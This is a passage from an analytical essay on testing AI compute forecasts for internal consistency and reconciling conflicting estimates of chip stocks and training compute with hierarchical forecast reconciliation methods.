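| 3.4× | The leading company's chip capacity (Dean's forecast) | 2024–2027 |
| 3× | The world's chip capacity | 2025 |
| 2.25× | The world's chip capacity (Dean's forecast) | 2024–2027 |

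Only two pairs of figures describe the same thing. The 4× and Dean's 3.4× both describe growth in a leading company's chips, and they are consistent. The 3.4× is an average over three years, and the forecast has the company's average capacity growing 4× in 2025, 4× in 2026 and about 2.7× in 2027, so it matches OpenAI's record so far.

The 3× and 2.25× growth rates conflict, since both describe the world's stock of chips. Dean's higher starting estimate made the conflict hard to see in 2025, because two forecasts with different growth rates can give similar sizes for the stock, at least for a while.

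### Converting to the same unit, precision and date

Five tests help to find contradictions like this one. Units come first, because a mistake there can make every later test fail.

Dean's Agent-2, which finishes training in March 2027, uses about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. Nesov's forecast for a 2027 model is 6 × 10^27. The threefold gap combines four differences:

| | Dean | Nesov | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
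| Chips | 1.9 million H100e | 0.96 million H100e | 2 |
| Length of the run | 12 months | 3 months | 4 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Peak FLOP/s per H100e | 10^15 (16-bit) | 2 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 0.5 |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^27 | 3 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of two on the number of chips and a factor of four on run length, which makes an eightfold difference combined. Nesov's higher precision-adjusted speed and utilisation offset more than half of that difference, so comparing only the totals would understate how much the forecasts disagree.

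### Checking that no part exceeds its whole

According to Kumar and Manning, GPT-4o was the largest model of 2024 at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and accounted for about a tenth of that year's recorded training compute. Their figures imply a total of about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP for all developers. Dean estimates that OpenAI alone used 10^27 FLOP for training that year, 2.6 times that total.

The contradiction comes entirely from different definitions. Kumar and Manning count released models that meet the database's criteria, and they assign each model's compute to the year of its release. Dean counts everything OpenAI trained in 2024, including GPT-4.5, which was released in 2025.

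Adding up shares can reveal double counting. Epoch AI finds that five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five frontier developers used about 38% of the chips in operation. These shares add up to 109% because many chips appear twice, once under their owner and again under their user.

The same check finds a misprint in Kumar and Manning's breakdown of 2023 compute by model size. The printed percentages add up to only 98.6%. For the smaller models, the table prints fractions as if they were percentages, so 0.010 appears as 0.010% instead of 1.0%.

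### Multiplying the growth rates

Dean's annual growth rates for the world's stock (2.25×) and the leading company's share (1.5×) multiply to 3.4×, as they should. But the forecast's section on training runs gives the share's growth as 1.4×, which would make the product only 3.15×. The starting and final numbers of chips, 460,000 and 20 million, imply growth of 3.5× a year. Over three years, these rates multiply the company's compute by 38, 31 and 43 respectively. The differences are small compared with the other uncertainties.

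The test also shows why Dean's 3.4× doesn't fit all AI work in the world, although Kumar and Manning use it that way. The 1.5× would then mean that the world uses a larger share of its AI chips each year, with that share rising 7.6-fold from 2023 to 2028. Since the share cannot exceed 100%, it could have been at most 13% in 2023, which is implausible for expensive chips in short supply.

### Looking for the power and money

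A growth rate can pass the arithmetic tests and still require more power or money than anyone can supply. Kumar and Manning's method gives very different training totals for 2028 depending on whether compute grows 4.1× or 6.3× a year. The table converts both totals into hardware, using the GB200's power needs and Dean's cost of $15,000 per H100e for 2027.

| | 4.1× a year | 6.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
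| Training compute in 2028 | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chips needed all year | 13 million H100e | 106 million H100e |
| Power | 10 GW | 87 GW |
| Cost of the hardware | $190 billion | $1.6 trillion |

OpenAI alone expects to have at least 10 GW in 2027, so the lower total looks feasible. The higher total would need more power than Dean expected all the world's AI data centres to have at the end of 2027. The analysts' consensus is that the cloud companies will spend about $1.1 trillion a year on capex. If about half of that goes to AI servers, the hardware for the higher total would take roughly three years of their purchases. More efficient chips would reduce the power and the cost, but recorded training runs would still need an improbable share of all AI hardware. The test is strong evidence against 6.3×, but it doesn't show that 4.1× is right, because many lower rates would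 pass too.

A conversion between power and number of chips has to include the power used by other equipment as well as the chips. Epoch AI starts from a chip's thermal design power, the amount it can handle at peak use, which is 700 watts for an H100. With its share of the servers and other computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A forecaster who used 700 watts would think a data centre could power about twice as many chips as it can.

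### Comparing known runs with the available chips

The compute recorded for a training run must also be achievable on the chips available at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had 100,000 H100 equivalents from September 2024 and 200,000 from February 2025. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would have taken 133 days on the original chips, ending about a month before its release in February. Grok 4 would have taken 72 days on the larger cluster, which leaves ample time before its release in July. Both compute estimates are therefore plausible, though this test would be circular if Epoch AI had derived them from the same chips.

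Across the frontier as a whole, known training runs account for no more than 6% of the computation that the five developers' chips could have performed in 2025. The runs on Epoch AI's list for the first half of the year, together with Grok 4, GPT-5 and the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, add up to at most 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, while the chips could have performed about 3 × 10^28 FLOP over the full year. Most of the difference can be explained without unknown models, because developers also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments.

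The two Grok models make up over half of the known total, yet xAI had only about 11% of the five developers' chips. xAI may have put an unusually large share of its compute into final runs. The record also probably misses more of what the other developers trained.

### What causes a mismatch

Once a test has found a mismatch, the way the gap behaves over time can help to identify its cause.

| Cause | How the gap behaves |
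|---|---|
| Different definitions | The ratio between the estimates stays the same |
| Time lag | The gap disappears when one series moves forward or back in time |
| Incomplete coverage | The gap widens as developers disclose less |
| Measurement error | The gap varies without a pattern, and the intervals often overlap |
| Real disagreement | The forecasts agree about the past and separate later |

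Google's TPU v4 is an example of a difference in definition. Epoch AI compares chips by 8-bit speed and counts a TPU v4 as 0.14 H100e. Dean multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The TPU v4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so by Dean's measure it would count as 0.28 H100e. Dean's count would be twice Epoch AI's for any number of these chips.

A lag can look like a definitional gap when growth is steady. If sales triple every year and chips take three months to install, the number sold will always be 1.32 times the number installed. The two causes can be told apart only when growth changes. When growth in quarterly sales slowed from 6× to 2.5× a year, the ratio of quarterly sales to installations would have fallen from 1.57 to 1.26 if the gap came from a three-month delay, but stayed the same if it came from a difference in definitions.

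Shifting one series in time can also rule out a lag as the cause of a mismatch. Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power was about three-quarters of OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's memo. Epoch AI suggests that one reason may be that Anthropic's capacity grew late in the year. If so, Anthropic's spending should have caught up in early 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter. That is still only about 40% of the $7.8 billion OpenAI would have spent if its spending grew steadily from $16.3 billion in 2025 to $50 billion in 2026, so late growth probably isn't the main cause. Cheaper chips could be the main cause. Dividing the quarter's spending by each company's fleet at the end of 2025 gives $1.15 per H100e-hour for Anthropic and $2.05 for OpenAI. OpenAI's memo may also have overstated Anthropic's power.

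Incomplete coverage can distort growth as well as the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its explorer covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites. Suppose coverage had been 30% a year earlier and global capacity had grown 2.6× since. The total capacity of known sites would have grown 3.8×, because researchers had also found more of them. When developers disclose less, recorded growth is too slow.

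Coverage also depends on model size. Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its projections, which cover only notable models. Kumar and Manning think most models near the frontier qualify as notable, so leaving out the others affects their total less than their count of small models.

The widening gap between OpenAI's chips and its known runs is consistent with the database missing a growing share of runs, but a real move towards smaller models would produce the same pattern. If developers later disclose large runs from 2025, the gap for that year will shrink, which would suggest that missing runs explain at least part of it. Kumar and Manning similarly left 2024 out of their fit because the database takes several months to add new releases.

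Measurement error most likely explains the difference between the two estimates of OpenAI's fleet. The estimate from cloud spending was 32% higher than the one from power at the end of 2024 and 6% lower a year later. If the two used different definitions, the same one would normally be higher in both years. Their intervals also overlap in both years. Revisions to a single source can also reveal measurement error. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI list with 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, but the list from mid-2025 has 21 for the same period.

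The contradiction between Cotra's model and Epoch AI's study of limits is real. Both forecast the compute used in the largest training run, but for 2030 the historical trend gives over twenty times as much as Cotra's model. The gap comes mainly from different assumptions about how much a developer will be willing to spend on one run, so converting the forecasts to the same unit or date doesn't remove it.

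### Shared data

Agreement between the forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on Epoch AI. Epoch produced the trend, the study of limits, the chip counts and the estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to Epoch's database. Dean assumed that chip efficiency would keep growing 1.35× a year, the rate Epoch measured, and compared estimates of the big companies' chip stocks with Epoch's ranges.

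Epoch AI's study of limits, Kumar and Manning's forecast and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) all give a figure of 4.1× a year, but they are not three independent confirmations of it. The study of limits and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* both use the trend in Epoch AI's model database. Kumar and Manning got 4.1× by averaging two other rates with weights they call subjective, so their match with the others is a coincidence.

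The forecasters also comment on each other's work. Kumar and Manning thank Ben Cottier, David Owen and Josh You, all of whom have worked on Epoch AI's estimates, and Epoch AI thanks Dean in its 2026 analysis of developers' chips. This feedback probably improves each forecast, but it also makes the forecasts' errors more alike.

A standard formula gives an idea of how much this matters. If n equally reliable estimates have errors with an average correlation of r, together they are worth

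n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With r = 0.5, for example, eight estimates are worth only 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation between these forecasts, but it is surely well above zero.

Evidence from the companies themselves is a better check. Two estimates of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024, Dean's 460,000 H100e and Epoch AI's spending-based 506,000, both start from reports of the company's costs, so they are not independent. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity is separate evidence and suggests about 384,000.

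## How contradictory forecasts are reconciled

When two forecasts of the same quantity disagree, a forecaster can keep one and discard the other, or change both until they agree. With the simplest methods, the forecaster only has to decide which figure to trust. The most formal method requires an estimate of each figure's likely error.

### Trusting one level

*Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) describes a middle-out method alongside the top-down and bottom-up ones. A middle-out forecaster makes forecasts at an intermediate level, then adds them to get the total and divides them to get the parts. In all three methods, the parts sum to the total because every figure is derived from forecasts at a single level.

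Dean's forecast is top-down, from the world's chips to one company's models. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of the number of models is bottom-up, from individual models to a total. Calculations that start from OpenAI's budget or chip fleet are middle-out.

Top-down forecasters usually divide the total in historical proportions, so their forecasts of the parts are wrong when the proportions change. OpenAI's share of all AI chips sold rose from just under 6% to just under 9% during 2025. A forecaster who knew the exact world total for the end of 2025 but used the previous year's share would have estimated that OpenAI had about 1.15 million H100e instead of 1.74 million. Hyndman and colleagues prove that fixed proportions cannot guarantee unbiased forecasts of the parts (not systematically too high or too low), even if the forecast of the total is unbiased. Dean avoided fixed proportions by forecasting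 the share as well as the total.

Bottom-up forecasts usually did better than top-down ones in the studies that Hyndman and colleagues review, for example for company earnings, telephone demand and the GDP growth of 18 countries. One study found an exception where data at the lowest level were missing or unreliable. Training runs fit that exception because developers don't disclose many of them.

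Middle-out forecasts have the best evidence to start from, since OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity and the press has reported its spending. Adding up developers' compute gives a reasonable total for the frontier. Dividing a developer's compute among its models works badly, because the share that goes to its main training run can change greatly from year to year. OpenAI's main run used roughly 12% of its compute in 2024 and 0.5% in 2025.

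### Limits and judgement

A forecaster with estimates of several limits on training compute can use the lowest, as Epoch AI did in its study of power, chips, data and communication delays. This suits a question about what is feasible, but it tends to give too low an answer when the limits are uncertain, because the lowest estimate is often an underestimate. For example, if two limits are equal and each estimate independently has an even chance of being too low, the lower estimate will be too low three times out of four. The method also gives only an upper limit, and developers may use much less compute.

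Weighting by judgement uses all the estimates. Kumar and Manning, for example, gave Dean's growth rate three times the weight of the trend in recorded training runs. They also tried other weights, and the table shows the median forecast and growth rate that each weighting implies.

| Weight on the recorded trend | Growth per year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | Models above 10^27 FLOP |
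|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7× | 150 | 15 |
| 25% (their choice) | 4.1× | 165 | 27 |
| 33% | 4.4× | 178 | 30 |
| 50% | 4.9× | 195 | 41 |

The choice of weight changes the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by a factor of only 1.3, but over the five years from 2023 it changes total compute almost fourfold.

Averaging can also make a forecast look more certain than the evidence allows. Kumar and Manning add random variation to their growth rate with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.5, so about 90% of their simulations use rates between 3.3× and 4.9× a year. The recorded trend of 6.3× is one of the two figures behind the average, but it lies more than four standard deviations above the middle of that range, so the simulations almost never use a rate that high.

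### Weighting by uncertainty

Weights can instead be based on each estimate's uncertainty. The standard rule for independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so an estimate with half the standard deviation of another gets four times the weight.

Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024 illustrate the rule:

| Method | H100e | 90% interval | Weight |
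|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 74% |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 | 297,000–773,000 | 26% |
| Weighted average | 412,000 | 323,000–526,000 | |

The weights and the average come from a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale that assumes independent errors. Epoch AI uses the power estimate alone instead of averaging the two, because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity at the end of the year, while the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from yearly totals. The choice makes only a 7% difference here.

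Weighting forecasts by the inverse of their variance gives unreliable results when forecasters misjudge their own errors. A forecaster who halves an interval without new evidence gets four times the weight.

### Reconciling a whole hierarchy

A weighted average can combine two estimates of the same number. When forecasts at different levels conflict, the numbers are different but have to add up. National accountants have the same problem when separate estimates of production, income and spending disagree, and the economist Richard Stone and colleagues proposed a way to balance such accounts in 1942. Hyndman and colleagues developed a similar method for forecasts, now called hierarchical forecast reconciliation:

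1. Forecast every quantity at every level separately. These are the base forecasts, and they usually don't add up.
2. Write down which parts make up each total, in a table of ones and zeros called the summing matrix.
3. Adjust all the base forecasts together until they add up.

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, chose the adjustment that makes the total error variance as small as possible:

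ỹ = S (S′ W⁻¹ S)⁻¹ S′ W⁻¹ ŷ

- ŷ is the list of base forecasts, and ỹ is the list of reconciled ones.
- S is the summing matrix, and S′ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped.
- W is the covariance matrix of the errors in the base forecasts. Its diagonal holds the variance of each error, and the other entries measure how far each pair of errors tends to move together.
- The exponent ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse, the equivalent of dividing by the matrix.

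Everything to the right of the first S combines the base forecasts into new forecasts for the parts. The first S then adds up the parts to get the totals. The sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix is its trace, so statisticians call the method minimum trace reconciliation. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) describes it as the state of the art for forecasts that give a single number. Reconciliation can also improve accuracy, as *Hierarchical Forecasting* (Athanasopoulos, Gamakumara and colleagues, 2022) found for Australian GDP.

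The following example divides the world's operating AI chips, measured in millions of H100e, between the five leading developers and everyone else. The first two base forecasts match Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, but the third and all the standard deviations are invented. The summing matrix has the rows (1, 1) for the world, (1, 0) for the five developers and (0, 1) for everyone else.

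The parts add up to 18.1 million, which exceeds the world forecast by 2.1 million. With a single total and independent errors, the formula reduces to

adjustment = gap × variance of the forecast ÷ sum of the variances

| | Base forecast | Standard deviation | Variance | Adjustment | Reconciled | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16 | 2 | 4 | +0.6 | 16.6 | 1.7 |
| Five developers | 6.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
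| Everyone else | 12 | 3 | 9 | −1.4 | 10.6 | 1.7 |

Reconciliation changes the least certain forecast the most. It also makes the estimate for everyone else much more certain, because the other two figures limit what it can be.

*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, 2026) proves that the result is still a set of weighted averages. There are two ways to estimate the five developers' chips. One is the direct forecast of 6.1 million, with a variance of 0.64. The other is the world forecast minus the forecast for everyone else, which gives 4 million with a variance of 13. Weighting the two estimates by the inverse of their variances gives 6.0 million, the same result as the formula.

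Simpler methods give different answers from the same base forecasts:

| Method | World | Five developers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 18.1 | 6.1 | 12.0 |
| Top-down, in the proportions of the base forecasts | 16.0 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| Equal weights | 16.7 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| Weighted by variance | 16.6 | 6.0 | 10.6 |

Hyndman and colleagues proposed the equal-weight version, which needs no estimate of the errors. In this example it moves all three forecasts by 0.7 million, almost a full standard deviation for the five developers, whose forecast is the most reliable of the three.

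None of the eight forecasts and sets of estimates for AI compute uses this method. Epoch AI's model of developers' chips comes closest, since it combines evidence on chip ownership, power and spending, but it doesn't adjust the developers' estimates to fit a world total. Reconciliation would also need a separate forecast for everyone else. If a forecaster gets that figure by subtracting the frontier forecast from the world total, the numbers add up automatically and there is nothing to reconcile.

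The formula assumes unbiased base forecasts, as *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (2021) explains, and this requirement is hard to meet for AI compute. A sum of known training runs is bound to be too low because it leaves out the unknown ones. Reconciling it with an estimate based on chips would wrongly lower the total, so the forecaster has to correct for the missing runs first.

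The method also requires the covariance matrix W, which statisticians normally estimate from past errors. According to *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024), this is not always feasible for complex hierarchies and long horizons. When it isn't, forecasters can treat all errors as equally large, or use the variances and ignore the correlations. *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* (2021) describes a compromise that shrinks the estimated correlations towards zero. All of these options still require past errors or a guess in their place. For AI compute, there are only a few years of comparable forecasts and outcomes, so forecasters would derive the entries in W mainly from their own intervals.

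### Products and logarithms

The summing matrix handles addition, but most steps in a compute forecast are multiplications. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(training FLOP) = log(chips) + log(FLOP/s per chip) + log(utilisation) + log(seconds) + log(training share)

Logarithms also suit the errors, because forecasters often know these quantities only to within a multiplicative factor. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of double the true value is off by the same amount as an estimate of half the true value.

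In another invented example, a company has 1 million H100e, runs them at 30% utilisation and uses 40% of them for training. This gives 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP of training in a year. A separate estimate based on the company's training budget gives 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same rule now divides the fourfold gap in proportion to the variances of the logarithms.

| | First estimate | Accurate to within a factor of | Reconciled |
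|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million H100e | 1.3 | 950,000 H100e |
| Utilisation | 30% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Training share | 40% | 2 | 28% |
| Training compute from the budget | 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

Multiplying the reconciled factors gives 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in both calculations. Most of the adjustment is to the budget estimate, and the chip count barely changes. A fourfold gap could also mean that the two estimates use different definitions of training, in which case averaging them would be a mistake.

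Growth rates should also be averaged using logarithms. Kumar and Manning took an ordinary weighted average of 6.3× and 3.4×, which gives 4.1×. Averaging the logarithms with the same weights gives just under 4.0×, which lowers total compute by about 18% after five years.

Logarithms create a new difficulty when a forecast covers several developers. Each developer's compute is a product, but the frontier's compute is a sum, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, deal with the same problem in unemployment rates, where the rate is a ratio but the numbers of unemployed people add up across regions. Their method searches for the set of figures closest to the base forecasts that satisfies every constraint:

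minimise (z − ŷ)′ W⁻¹ (z − ŷ), subject to g(z) = 0

Here z is a candidate set of figures, and g(z) measures how far z is from satisfying each constraint. W gives less weight to changes in uncertain figures.

If all the constraints are sums, moving the forecasts to the closest consistent set cannot increase the overall error measured in this way, although it may make individual figures less accurate. This is not guaranteed when some constraints are products or ratios, but Girolimetto and colleagues still found significant improvements in tests on US death rates and Australian unemployment. Their method adjusts single numbers, whereas many compute forecasts are ranges. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) extends the approach to probability distributions and tests it on population ratios in Switzerland and tourism ratios in Australia.

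### When errors are shared

Both examples assume independent errors, but Epoch AI based its estimates of the world's chips and the five developers' chips partly on the same sales data. If chipmakers sold more than Epoch AI estimates, both figures are probably too low.

If these two errors have a correlation of 0.5 in the first example, the reconciled figures become 16.6 million for the world, 6.13 million for the five developers and 10.4 million for everyone else. The estimate for the five developers now rises slightly, even though the parts originally added up to more than the world forecast. The gap is evidence that the world forecast is too low, and when that forecast is too low, the forecast for the five developers probably is as well.

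Correlation also affects how much a second estimate adds. If the errors in the power and spending estimates of OpenAI's chips had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the spending estimate would fall from 26% to 7%. The average would then be hardly more certain than the power estimate alone. At a correlation of about 0.6, the best weight would be zero, so Epoch AI's choice to use only the power estimate would be right. The true correlation is probably lower, because the two estimates rest on separate evidence.

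Epoch AI includes some correlations in its estimates for single developers, such as a correlation of 0.5 between DeepMind's share of Google's cloud compute and its share of Google's internal compute. But it treats the errors in its estimates of Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs as independent, which it acknowledges is a simplification. An error in Google's total would move both estimates in the same direction, while Google might also buy more of one chip because it bought less of the other. Treating the errors as independent gives a range of 4.25–5.85 million H100e for the compute Google owned at the end of 2025. If the errors always moved together, the range would be about 4.0–6.1 million.

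### The precedent of data-centre electricity

Forecasters of data-centre electricity faced a similar conflict between extrapolation and counting equipment. Several widely quoted analyses scaled up older figures in line with demand for data-centre services, which gave a doubling of electricity use in a decade. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, instead added up the electricity used by servers, storage, network equipment and cooling. They found that the world's data centres used about 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although the amount of computing had grown 6.5-fold.

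The extrapolations had left out efficiency gains. Computing grew about 1.26× a year over that period, but the energy needed per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year, so total energy use barely changed.

US data centres' electricity use rose from about 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, according to a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and servers for AI were a major reason. Masanet and Shehabi helped write that report, which also counted equipment. The earlier count had been right about 2018, but a forecaster who extended its flat trend to 2023 would have been badly wrong.

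Chips' energy efficiency is improving too slowly to offset the current growth in AI computing capacity. If the world's capacity grows 2.6× a year and chips do 1.33–1.52× as much work per watt each year, as EPRI expects, the power they need grows about 1.7–2.0× a year. For compute forecasts, the precedent supports using equipment counts to establish the present level, but not extending any trend, flat or steep, without forecasting the factors behind it.

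### Checking against outcomes

Reconciliation makes forecasts consistent with one another, but they can all still be wrong. Only later data can show which method works best.

Forecasters can begin with a back-test, in which they use only the data available at an earlier date to predict years that have since passed. Kumar and Manning's test is less strict because the data they used to fit their model (2017–2023) included the years they tested it on (2020–2023).

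All 24 counts in their test fell within the 90% intervals, which they call considerable evidence that the forecasts are reliable. But four of the counts were zeros that the model had predicted as exactly zero, and some intervals were wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, for example, the interval was 36–128 and the count was 54. Good 90% intervals should miss about one outcome in ten, so a perfect record can mean the intervals are too wide. Fitting the model only to data up to 2019 would be a better test.

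Forecasts with a date and an interval can be scored once the outcome is known. A common rule for 90% intervals rewards narrow ranges but heavily penalises misses:

score = width of the interval + 20 × distance of the outcome from the interval

An interval forecast can be scored by adding its width to 20 times the distance between the interval and the outcome. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. Kumar and Manning forecast 3–11 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, with a median of 7. The known count is three, the lower bound of the interval, so the forecast scores 8. A narrower interval of 5–9 would have scored 4 + 20 × 2 = 44. For quantities that grow severalfold a year, such as total compute, the same rule works better on logarithms.

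Forecasts need to be scored on their separate factors as well as on the final result. Cotra's 2020 forecast for the largest training run of 2025 was close partly because two errors nearly cancelled, while Dean's forecast for Agent-1 looks several times too high even though the chip forecasts behind it were accurate. A score based only on the largest run would favour Cotra's method and would not reflect how well Dean's worked for chips.

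A forecast's measured accuracy can change after the event because the outcome is also an estimate. Dean's forecast of the world's chip stock at the end of 2025 was up to 20% higher than Epoch AI's first estimate, from January 2026, but 10% lower than the later one.

A forecaster therefore has to record which version of the data each score uses, and keep old forecasts and estimates public after replacing them. Several years of these records, at every level from training runs to the world's chips, would also provide the past errors needed to estimate W.
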